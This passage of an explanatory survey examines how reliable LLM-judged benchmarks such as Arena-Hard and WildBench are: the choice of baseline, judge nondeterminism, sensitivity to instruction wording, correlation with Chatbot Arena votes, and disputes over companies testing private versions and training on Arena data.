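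The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, which gave a ranking with a Kendall's tau of 0.957 against the ranking from all pairs. The worst was o3, the strongest model, at 0.818. Of the 231 pairs among the 22 models, the ranking with Gemma as the baseline reversed about 5, and the ranking with o3 reversed about 21.

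A very strong baseline makes many prompts of little use for ranking the other models. o3, for example, beat all of them on about 500 of the 750 prompts. The researchers call a prompt informative for two models if the judge's verdicts on them against the baseline differ. By this measure, 45% of comparisons were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3-mini, the highest share for any baseline. LMArena therefore chose well in using o3-mini as the baseline for the hard prompts, given the models of that time.

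Even with a good baseline, there are too few informative prompts to separate close rivals. If one model does better than another on 55% of the informative prompts, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires 617 of them. That is about 1,010 prompts in total with o3-mini as the baseline and 1,370 with o3, but version 2 has only 750. If the better model wins 60% of the informative prompts, 250 to 340 prompts in total are enough.

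The best and worst baselines differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in Kendall's tau with human rankings, depending on the judge, while the best and worst judges differed by 0.18. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline and the choice of judge have comparable effects. The comparison makes the baseline's effect look slightly larger relative to the judge's, since the best and worst of 22 baselines will usually be further apart than the best and worst of 5 judges.

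WildBench's results also suggest that one baseline of middling strength can work as well as three. Without the length penalty, comparing models only with Claude 3 Haiku, the middle baseline, gave a rank correlation with Chatbot Arena about as high as averaging the results against all three. The other two baselines may still help to separate models at the top and bottom of the list.

Some comparisons don't need an outside baseline. A developer testing whether a new version of a model beats the old one can compare the two directly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that with three models, judging every pair takes no more verdicts than comparing each with a fourth model as baseline.

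### What happens as a baseline ages

A baseline that starts in the middle of the field becomes a weak one as new models improve, and scores against it then separate strong models less. The Bradley–Terry model treats a difference in strength as a ratio of odds. A 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 to 1, so a model that scores 60% has 1.5 times the odds of one that scores 50%. A 95% win rate means odds of 19 to 1, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 28.5 to 1, or 96.6%. The same difference in strength therefore changes the score by 10 points in the middle of the scale but by only 1.6 points near the top.

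Confidence intervals also narrow as win rates approach 100%, but not enough to compensate for the smaller gaps between models' win rates. Detecting the same difference in strength takes more than five times as many verdicts at a 95% win rate as at 50%.

This compression was still moderate on the version 0.1 leaderboard in the paper by Li and colleagues, where the top five models scored between 77.6% and 79.3% against a GPT-4 from March 2023. At that level, a difference in strength that produces a 10-point gap in the middle of the scale would still produce a gap of about 6 points. The five models, three of them versions of GPT-4, therefore scored close together mainly because they were similar in strength.

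Version 2's much stronger baseline, o3-mini, moved the compression of scores from the top of the scale to the bottom. The two NVIDIA models in *RSI Arena* scored 12.0% and 0.6%, which in odds is as large a gap as that between 50% and about 96%. The strongest models of late 2026 are far ahead of o3-mini, which dates from January 2025, so their scores should increasingly bunch together at the top.

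Replacing the baseline with a stronger model gives top models room to score higher again, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. For example, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro as its Arena-Hard baseline, so a model must be much stronger to score 50% there than on the official leaderboard.

A benchmark that changes its baseline can convert old scores to the new scale by comparing the two baselines. If a model has odds of 4 to 1 against the old baseline, and the old baseline has odds of 0.5 to 1 against the new one, the model's predicted odds against the new baseline are 4 × 0.5 = 2 to 1, a win rate of 67%. This assumes that strengths are consistent across opponents, but LLM judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on the same prompt.

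WildBench's three baselines allow a rough test of this assumption. When rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 100%, GPT-4 Turbo gets 72.7% against Claude 3 Haiku, and Haiku gets 60.7% against Llama 2 70B. Multiplying the odds predicts 80.4% for GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2, and the judge's verdicts gave 79.2%. The inconsistencies on single prompts seem to largely average out over a thousand tasks, so a benchmark could replace its baseline without judging every old model again, with an error of about one percentage point.

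## How much verdicts change when the judge is rerun or instructed differently

A benchmark's verdicts can change on a second run even when its prompts, answers, baseline and judge stay the same. Developers usually try to prevent this by fixing the judge's version and setting its temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. At zero, the model always picks the most probable one, so the same input should produce the same output.

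In practice, a hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Providers also process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the arithmetic. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that the main cause is varying server load, which changes the batch size. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the judge writes, and everything after it may differ too. This can happen at many points when a judge writes several hundred words before its verdict.

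### Eight setups for one judge

In October 2026, Yorke measured how much this matters on Arena-Hard. The study took version 2's 500 hard prompts, with existing answers from GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline, o3-mini, and changed only the instructions to the judge, GPT-4.1. Three choices with two options each make eight setups:

- **Criteria:** Arena-Hard's own instructions, or new ones that put accuracy above helpfulness and no longer have the judge draft its own answer.
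- **Output:** reasoning followed by a verdict, or the verdict alone.
- **Framing:** no description of the task, or a sentence telling the judge that the prompt comes from a coding-assistance task.

The default setup uses Arena-Hard's criteria, with reasoning and no description. Yorke ran it three times and the other seven setups twice each, all on one day at temperature zero. The judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 17,000 calls across the 17 runs.

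Yorke scored each verdict from −2 (o3-mini significantly better) to +2 (GPT-4.1 mini significantly better) and averaged the scores from the two answer orders. A positive average is a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one is a loss, and zero is a tie. The total score is the average over all prompts, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. It spaces the verdicts equally, but giving "significantly better" verdicts triple weight, as Arena-Hard does, led to the same conclusions.

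### What a rerun changes

Test–retest disagreement is the share of prompts whose outcome (win, tie or loss) changes when the same setup runs again. For the default setup it was 21.2%, even though the three runs had similar totals of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5.

The total stays steady because changes in opposite directions cancel. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in GPT-4.1 mini's favour and 49 in o3-mini's, a net difference of seven. If each of the 105 had moved in a random direction, the net difference would typically be about ten. Most of the changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other.

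Verdicts changed most often on prompts where the average verdict was close to a tie. The table groups prompts by margin, the size of the average verdict regardless of which model it favours. Yorke calculated the margin from a separate run so that the runs used to count changes didn't also define the groups.

| Margin | Outcomes that changed on a rerun |
|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
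| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

Yorke counts a margin of 0.5 as a win or a loss. Such a margin can mean that the judge called a tie with the answers in one order and slightly preferred one of them in the other order. Counting these cases as ties lowers the disagreement only to 19.3%, so the rule explains little of it.

Some of the unstable prompts may have two equally good answers. On three prompts where Yorke could check the answers, both models passed, yet the judge still picked winners, and the winner varied with the setup. But the judge was also unstable on at least one clear case. On a competitive-programming prompt with three worked examples, GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed them all. In an earlier run in May, the judge's default setup gave the failing program a decisive win, and a repeat in August reversed the verdict. One case can't show how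 often this happens, and because the study has no correct verdicts for most prompts, it's unclear how much of the instability comes from ambiguous prompts and how much from an unreliable judge.

### What new instructions change

Some of the disagreement between two setups would have appeared on a rerun anyway. Yorke therefore calculates an excess, the share of outcomes that differ between the two setups minus the average of their test–retest disagreement. The accuracy-first setup differed from the default on 26.9% of prompts. Test–retest disagreement was 19.3% for the accuracy-first setup and 21.2% for the default, an average of about 20.2%, so the excess is 6.7 percentage points.

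Suppose that, on one prompt, the judge returns a win 80% of the time and a tie 20% of the time under the default setup, and new instructions swap those rates. Two runs of either setup will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. One run of each will disagree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, an excess of 36 points over rerunning the same setup. If the instructions had made no difference, all of these rates would be 32% and the excess would be zero. The excess also rises when one setup is merely more consistent than the other, because that too changes the odds of each outcome.

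The table compares each setup with the default.

| Setup | Change in total score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Setup's own test–retest disagreement | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Accuracy first, coding description | −0.35 | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 |
| Verdict alone | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
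| Verdict alone, coding description | −3.52 | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 |
| Accuracy first, verdict alone | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |
| All three changes | −3.71 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 |

Putting accuracy first in the judge's criteria barely changed the total, with a 95% interval for the change of −1.90 to +0.95. It changed more than a quarter of the individual outcomes, but rerunning the judge with the original criteria would have changed about three quarters as many.

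The coding description had a small effect, mostly on the mathematics prompts, which it described incorrectly. The excess was 5.5 points on those prompts and 2.2 points on the coding prompts, where it could be due to chance.

Asking the judge for only a verdict, without an explanation, had by far the largest effect. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, while the winner switched on only 4.0% of prompts. The new ties probably replaced more wins than losses, because the score fell to 49.4 and would have stayed above 50 if they had replaced both in proportion. This setup also drops the instructions to draft an answer and correct mistakes, so the missing explanation may not be the only cause.

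The verdict-alone setups were the most repeatable, but not necessarily the most accurate. A prompt also counts as a tie if the judge picks a different winner when the answers are swapped, so a judge that always favoured whichever answer came first would record a tie on every prompt in every run. The published tie rates don't show how many ties arose this way.

Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results (26.4%) had the same outcome in all 17 runs. In eight of those runs the judge was told to give only its verdict, which produced more ties, so the figure reflects that change as well as random variation.

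### Leaderboard positions and other judges

Small changes in the total can still change a model's rank when other models have similar scores. Yorke scored each default run by Arena-Hard's own method and ranked GPT-4.1 mini against published results for 27 other models. It came 11th, 7th and 11th. Several models ranked near it were within about two points, so it could move four places without any change to its answers or the judge's instructions.

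The 21.2% figure is probably higher than it would be on most benchmarks. Yorke chose two models whose published comparison was close to 50%, which makes near-ties common. Each outcome also combines two verdicts, and either can change. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested a wider range of models and used one order per pair. Four judges compared ten models with Arena-Hard version 0.1's baseline, ten times each at temperature zero.

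The table shows how often two runs gave different verdicts on the same pair. It also shows how many of the nine pairs of adjacent models on each judge's leaderboard were too close to rank with 95% confidence, first for a hypothetical judge whose verdicts never change between runs and then for a single run of the real judge.

| Judge | Verdicts that differed between runs | Unresolved neighbours, steady judge | Unresolved neighbours, real judge |
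|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

The limited number of prompts is therefore the main obstacle to telling closely ranked models apart. Making the judge perfectly repeatable would resolve at most one more pair of neighbours. The number of unresolved pairs would be smaller, though, in a group with larger gaps than these ten models have.

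Gemini's top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs, although Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B swapped places in four of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. On AlpacaEval, 9.71% of its verdicts differed between runs, the highest rate in the study. These rates may be too low, because Ayyagari couldn't rule out that the provider sometimes returned a stored reply instead of running the judge again.

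### Repeating a verdict

Several verdicts on the same pair of answers can be combined by majority vote. To test how many verdicts this takes, Yagubyan (*The Coin Flip Judge?*, 2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare answers to 29 questions 50 times each. At the default temperature of 1, about 14% of verdicts differed from the majority for that question. At temperature zero, with ten repeats, the share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini but only to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

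At temperature 1, a single verdict matched the majority verdict from 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Using three verdicts raised the match rate to about 90%, and using eleven raised it to 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 verdicts. The sample is small, and both judges come from OpenAI. The order of the answers also varied between repeats, so position bias may account for some of the changes in verdict.

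A majority vote also depends on the wording of the instructions. Yagubyan wrote two versions with the same meaning and tested both judges on ten questions. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases.

### Wording that should make no difference

Yorke's setups asked the judge for different things, so some changes in its verdicts were reasonable. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on instructions that differed only in wording. For example, one version asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and another whether it was "accurate". Each judge answered both versions twice, so the researchers could subtract the disagreement that came from rerunning the same instruction, much as Yorke did.

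Rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The loss was 5.7 points for judging whether a statement was true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two answers and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Much of the difference comes from the scale, since the loss on coherence shrank by 59% when the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low. A judge has even more room to shift by a point on WildBench's ten-point WB-Score, though such shifts may average out over 1,000 tasks. Arena-Hard's format is closer to choosing between two answers. After allowing for similarities between models from the same developer, the researchers couldn't establish that the loss on the two-answer task exceeded 2 points, their threshold for practical importance.

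Changing the wording of the judge's instructions can shift the average verdict. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests, and a judge classifies each reply as harmful or safe. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same replies under 12 versions of the instructions, and the measured rate of harmful replies moved by up to 24.2 points. Comparing two answers partly avoids this problem because a stricter judge is stricter with both, but when the judge grades each reply alone, stricter instructions push every verdict in the same direction and so shift the average.

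Different instructions can also change the kind of mistake a judge makes while its average accuracy stays steady. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models check answers to 600 exam questions against the correct ones. More detailed instructions rarely affected accuracy, which averaged 96.5%. But with those instructions, the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. At that accuracy, a judge makes only about 21 errors, so the share is based on few cases. The accuracy may also be overstated, because the researchers treated the judges' own verdicts as the truth wherever at least 90% of the setups agreed.

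### Agreement between judges

Cohen's κ (kappa) measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 70% of prompts and would agree on 40% by chance, κ is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Yorke used a version that gives partial credit for verdicts close together on the five-step scale.

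GPT-4.1's default runs agreed with each other at a κ of 0.763, which is a fairer standard for other judges than perfect agreement. Agreement between different judges was lower, at 0.549 for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.478 for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.435 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini.

Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini as the judge moved the total by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of the outcomes. Replacing it with Claude lowered the total by 3.97 points and changed 35.0%. A developer who chose a replacement judge by its total would pick Gemini, although Claude agreed with GPT-4.1 on more prompts. These differences may not come from the models alone, because Yorke ran Claude and Gemini only once, in May, and with different settings from GPT-4.1's. Gemini, for example, ran with its reasoning switched off.

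Norman and colleagues measured repeatability with Krippendorff's α, a statistic related to κ that handles more than two runs. GPT-4.1 scored 0.955 on MT-Bench answers and 0.891 on the harder JudgeBench. Both are well above Yorke's 0.763, which would be expected if closely matched answers make a judge less consistent. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of their 17 judges, at 0.992 on MT-Bench, but it was repeating a bias, since it also changed its verdict most often when the answers swapped places, on 18.9% of pairs.

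Disagreement between judges becomes a practical problem when a company retires the model that a benchmark relies on. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing the new judge on a fixed set of examples first. If every score has shifted by the same amount, adjusting the scores is enough. If the examples have changed places in the ranking, the paper concludes that no single correction can restore the old scores, so the benchmark has to judge the old answers again. If the new judge can no longer tell the examples apart, the paper says the benchmark shouldn't publish that judge's scores.

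### Comparing averages and labelling single answers

Yorke's results support using Arena-Hard to compare two models' averages when the gap is large enough. Rerunning the judge moved the default total by 0.5 to 1.2 points, and changing the instructions or the judge moved it by up to about four points. A ten-point lead should therefore remain after either change, but a three-point lead measured with one setup might not.

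Individual verdicts are much less dependable. In Yorke's study, 49 prompts moved against GPT-4.1 mini between two identical runs. A developer checking where an updated model does worse could therefore find that many apparent failures even if the update had changed none of its answers. The same instability could affect single verdicts used to label training data or to decide which answers need a safety review. Yorke suggests these consequences but didn't test them. The rates of changed verdicts come from one closely matched pair of models and mainly one judge, and should be lower for models that are further apart.

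Keeping only decisive verdicts would remove much of the instability, since only about 5% of outcomes with a margin of 1.5 or more changed on a rerun. But it would also discard the close comparisons, which may matter most to a developer choosing between two similar versions of a model. A pass mark based on single verdicts also needs a rule for ties. If a company required a model to beat the baseline on 40% of prompts, asking the judge for the verdict alone could turn a pass into a failure, because many wins would become ties.

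## How closely the scores match human votes

A judge can give consistent verdicts and still rank models differently from the people it stands in for. The Arena-Hard and WildBench papers therefore compare their rankings with Chatbot Arena's, which are based on human votes. The best-known figures from these comparisons, both from 2024, are 98.6% for Arena-Hard and 0.98 for WildBench. They are different statistics, calculated on different sets of models.

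### What a rank correlation misses

Li and colleagues compared three benchmarks with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 20 models in April 2024, based on votes on English prompts.

| Measure | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.800 | 0.779 | 0.642 |
| Pairs in a different order from the voters', out of 190 | 19 | 21 | 34 |
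| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

MT-Bench's rank correlation with human votes is almost as high as Arena-Hard's, but it ordered 34 pairs of models differently from the voters, compared with 19 for Arena-Hard. These counts follow directly from Kendall's tau. MT-Bench also separated only about a quarter as many pairs as Arena-Hard.

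Spearman's formula hides this because it squares the distance between a model's two ranks, so small displacements barely lower the correlation. If a benchmark ranked 20 models correctly except that it swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on, every model would be in the wrong place, but the correlation would still be 0.985. A developer using that list to choose between two similar models would get the wrong answer half the time or more.

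Separability has the opposite weakness, since it ignores whether the models are ranked correctly. A benchmark that scored models by the alphabetical order of their names would separate every pair, because resampling the prompts would never change the scores. Li and colleagues therefore proposed two more measures.

Agreement with confidence compares the benchmark with the human votes one pair of models at a time. A pair scores +1 if both confidently rank the two models in the same order, −1 if they confidently rank them in opposite orders, and 0 if either can't confidently separate them. The final figure is the average across pairs, so seven confident agreements, one confident disagreement and two undecided pairs give (7 − 1)/10, or 60%.

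The published agreement figures can't follow this definition exactly. Pairs that a benchmark doesn't separate count as zero, so its agreement can't exceed the share of pairs it separates, yet Arena-Hard separates 87.4% of pairs and has an agreement of 90.9%. The figures make sense if the calculation left out pairs that the human votes couldn't separate. The votes separated 163 pairs (85.8%), and the 43 pairs that MT-Bench separated equal about 26% of that number, almost exactly its published agreement. (The paper's text gives 22.6%, which is MT-Bench's separability.) On this reading, MT-Bench's agreement is low because it didn't separate most pairs, and it almost never confidently ranked a pair in the opposite order to the votes.

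The pair-rank Brier score doesn't need a cut-off between separated and undecided. For each pair, it takes the benchmark's probability that one model is worse than the other, based on the bootstrap, and compares it with the order in the human ranking:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the voters ranked that model lower and 0 if they didn't. A benchmark that gives an order a probability of 60% scores 0.16 on that pair if the voters chose the same order and 0.36 if they didn't. With a probability of 90%, it scores 0.01 or 0.81. A benchmark that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

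On Arena-Hard's leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus scores 60.4 and Gemma 2 27B scores 57.5. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the pair counts as undecided for separability. But if the two errors are independent, the bootstrap still gives Opus about a 95% chance of being ahead. The Brier score takes such probabilities into account and penalizes a wrong prediction less when it is made with less confidence. MT-Bench's wrong predictions are less confident than AlpacaEval's, so it can get a better Brier score despite separating far fewer pairs.

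Arena-Hard separates 87.4% of model pairs, slightly more than the 85.8% that Chatbot Arena separates with over a million votes. This doesn't make Arena-Hard more accurate than the voters, because narrow confidence intervals don't rule out bias.

### Arena-Hard's 93.2%, 96.7% and 98.6%

Li and colleagues published several rank correlations between benchmark scores and human votes for the same 20 models. The correlations differ in which human votes they use and in whether style control is applied to the scores, the votes, both or neither. Style control is a regression that removes the effect of length and formatting.

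| Human ranking | Arena-Hard score | Rank correlation | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | No style control | 0.932 | 19 |
| Hard English prompts | No style control | 0.967 | 12 |
| Hard English prompts, style-controlled | No style control | 0.949 | 14 |
| Hard English prompts, style-controlled | Style-controlled | 0.986 | 6 |

The correlation rises when the votes come from hard prompts, which is reasonable because Arena-Hard consists of hard prompts. It rises again when both rankings use style control. The paper's abstract gives the highest figure, 98.6%, as the correlation with human preference rankings and doesn't mention either condition. Arena-Hard's agreement with confidence, a different measure, is also 98.6% on hard prompts without style control.

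The correlation of 0.932 is the relevant measure of how well ordinary Arena-Hard scores from 2024 predicted the general leaderboard. With 20 models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.97.

The last row is nonetheless the most informative about bias. If Arena-Hard's scores matched human votes mainly because the judge and the voters both favored long, formatted answers, controlling for those preferences in both the scores and the votes should have lowered the correlation, but it rose. Other shared preferences, outside the four style features, could still contribute to the agreement.

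### Six models behind WildBench's 0.98

WildBench reports a Pearson correlation, which compares scores with ratings rather than ranks with ranks. Lin and colleagues calculated it between WB-Reward, the pairwise metric, without its length penalty, and Chatbot Arena's May 2024 ratings on hard English prompts. The correlation was 0.973 across 14 models and 0.984 across the top six, where Arena-Hard's was 0.909. They give the top models more weight because future models will mostly compete with those.

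With only six models, these correlations are uncertain. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.86 to 0.998 for WB-Reward's 0.984 and about 0.37 to 0.99 for Arena-Hard's 0.909. The gap between the two is somewhat less uncertain than these intervals suggest, because both benchmarks ranked the same models, but the published scores show that it is still fragile.

| Model | Arena rating | WB-Reward | WB-Score | Arena-Hard |
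|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,251 | 34.6 | 64.7 | 82.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,232 | 20.1 | 63.1 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,213 | 21.0 | 60.4 | 41.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,187 | 7.2 | 55.5 | 46.8 |
| Mistral Large | 1,158 | −10.5 | 54.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,144 | −14.6 | 45.7 | 20.6 |

WB-Reward and Arena-Hard each put one pair of neighbouring models in the wrong order, so both have a rank correlation of 0.943 with the human votes. WB-Reward's higher Pearson correlation, 0.984 against Arena-Hard's 0.909, therefore comes from how evenly the scores are spaced, not from a better ranking. WB-Score ranks all six models correctly but has a lower Pearson correlation than WB-Reward, at 0.955. Without Llama 3 70B, Arena-Hard's Pearson correlation rises to 0.968, higher than WB-Score's 0.954 and close to WB-Reward's 0.990.

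The comparison also changes when all 14 models are included, with Arena-Hard's rank correlation (0.965) falling between those of WB-Score (0.943) and WB-Reward (0.978). The evidence supports the conclusion that both benchmarks tracked human votes well in 2024, but not that WildBench tracked them better than Arena-Hard.

### Large gaps and close rivals

A high correlation is easy to reach when the models differ greatly in strength. Suppose a benchmark's errors, converted to Chatbot Arena's rating scale, have a standard deviation of e points, and the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of s. The expected correlation is then:

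r = s/√(s² + e²)

The ratings of WildBench's 14 models ran from 980 to 1,251, with a standard deviation of nearly 80 points. If the benchmark estimated these ratings with an error of 25 points, its correlation with them would be 80/√(6,400 + 625), or about 0.95. In November 2026 the Arena's top ten models were within 26 points of each other, which corresponds to a standard deviation of around 8. With the same error, the benchmark's correlation with the ratings of those ten models would be only about 0.30.

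Even the "top six" models in WildBench's comparison weren't closely matched. GPT-4 Turbo led Llama 3 8B by 107 points, enough to win about 65% of their battles.

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found in experiments that automatic rankings became much less accurate when the models performed similarly. It also found that a judge's accuracy on single answers doesn't always predict how well it ranks models. One possible reason is that random mistakes average out over hundreds of prompts, while a judge that makes fewer mistakes can still rank models badly if most of its mistakes favour the same model.

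### Checks on newer models

The correlations fell when researchers tested stronger models. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared benchmarks with Chatbot Arena's April 2025 ranking of 23 models. The table gives rank correlations with this human ranking, with and without style control.

| Benchmark | Style-controlled votes | Uncontrolled votes |
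|---|---|---|
| IFEval, lenient marking | 0.919 | 0.893 |
| Arena-Hard prompts, GPT-4o as judge | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.761 | 0.839 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.815 |

Arena-Hard's agreement with human votes held up much better than AlpacaEval's. However, its style-controlled version matched even the style-controlled votes slightly less well than the plain version did, the reverse of the 2024 result. This doesn't show that style control does harm, because with 23 models a correlation of 0.905 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.79 to 0.96. Still, the 98.6% figure is not a reliable guide to how well the scores will match votes on other models.

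IFEval predicted human preferences about as well as Arena-Hard without using a judge, which is harder to reconcile with the usual case for LLM judges. It uses code to check whether a model followed precise instructions, such as a minimum length. The two benchmarks probably did similarly well because the 23 models ranged from the small Gemma 2 2B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and better models are better at most things. A correlation of 0.9 over such a range shows that a benchmark measures something related to general ability, but it isn't strong evidence that the benchmark captures what people value in an open-ended answer.

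Averaging models' ranks on IFEval and Arena-Hard raised the correlation with style-controlled votes to 0.946. The two benchmarks' errors evidently differ and partly cancel out when averaged.

The largest check of Arena-Hard version 2 is much less favourable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their rankings of 22 models with Chatbot Arena's. Even when a judge had compared every pair of models on all 750 prompts, Kendall's tau with the human ranking was only 0.33 to 0.51, depending on the judge. The best judge, GPT-OSS 120B, ordered 56 of the 231 pairs of models (24%) differently from the voters, and the worst, Qwen3 8B, ordered 77 (33%) differently. For version 0.1, the figure was 10% on the general English ranking.

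Using a single baseline explains little of the gap between the judge's ranking and the human one. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, single-baseline rankings had an average tau of 0.90 with the judge's own full ranking, but 0.48 with the human ranking. The average agreement between DeepSeek's full ranking and the voters also barely changed as the number of prompts rose from 50 to 750. Random noise would shrink with more prompts, so most of the gap must come from a consistent difference between what the judge and the voters preferred, or between the prompts they saw.

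Some of that difference comes from how the check was designed. The human ranking covers everything people ask on the site, while two thirds of version 2's prompts are about code or mathematics. The human ratings were probably style-controlled, since that is the Arena's default, but the judges' rankings weren't. The five judges were all open models, not version 2's default or official judges. Agreement could be considerably higher in a comparison that used those judges, votes on hard prompts, and the same style control on both sides.

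The most recent check, from October 2026, is closer to the older results. Among the ten agent-trained chatbots in *RSI Arena*, the rank correlation with blind human votes was 0.95 for WildBench and 0.85 for Arena-Hard version 2, the two highest of all the benchmarks tested. For two competition-mathematics tests, it was 0.10 and −0.30. With ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 could be due to chance, and the rough intervals for WildBench (0.80 to 0.99) and Arena-Hard (0.47 to 0.96) overlap widely. WildBench may also have had an advantage because voters could pick ready-made questions from a bank that came mostly from WildChat, the source of WildBench's own questions.

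Ranking the ten models by the median length of their answers gave a rank correlation of 0.78 with the same votes, almost as high as Arena-Hard's.

### What voters reward

The value of a high correlation with human votes depends on how good the votes are. In *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Some of the short answers were plainly inadequate, so voters weren't necessarily wrong to reject them.

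The same pattern appears, more weakly, in Lin and colleagues' data. Average answer length correlates with human ratings at 0.554 across their 14 models and still at 0.472 among the top six. Length alone therefore produces some agreement between human voters and a judge that also favors longer answers.

Voters can also miss errors. When a judge prefers a different answer because it detected a bug the voters missed, its agreement with them falls just as it would if the judge had made a mistake.

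### Private tests and unequal access

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) makes a separate criticism, about how Chatbot Arena treats the companies on its leaderboard. The study analysed 2 million battles involving 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the site. They disclose this and say that their experience of submitting models prompted the study.

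"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published a score only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 such versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Because every rating depends partly on chance, the highest of several ratings will be too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good.

To demonstrate this, they submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap. Each score has a margin of about 21 points, so a difference of 17 is unremarkable. But a company can exploit this chance variation by publishing only its best score. With this much noise, publishing the better score of two identical models adds about 6 points on average, and publishing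 the best of 27 adds just over 20.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their simulation is weak evidence. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, and that the researchers chose this difference arbitrarily. Arena estimated that 50 private tests would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would fade as new votes came in.

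Unlike luck, a real difference in appeal doesn't fade in this way. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and a company that can test both will release the one voters prefer. Arena considers this a benefit because the site helps companies find their best model. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply didn't address picking the best of many versions, which he thinks encourages companies to game the system. Whether the practice does harm depends on whether the preferred version is more useful or only more pleasing, which can't be determined from the votes.

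The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI's 20.4%. Arena replied that open models account for 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% it understood the paper to claim. But the paper counts 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with only their weights published, for a total of 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the open models' share. Even so, Google and OpenAI together received about as much data as 124 open models combined.

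Training on Arena data can raise a model's Arena-Hard score. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an LLM judge and doesn't represent the live site. That is a fair defence of the site, but it makes the result more worrying for users of Arena-Hard.

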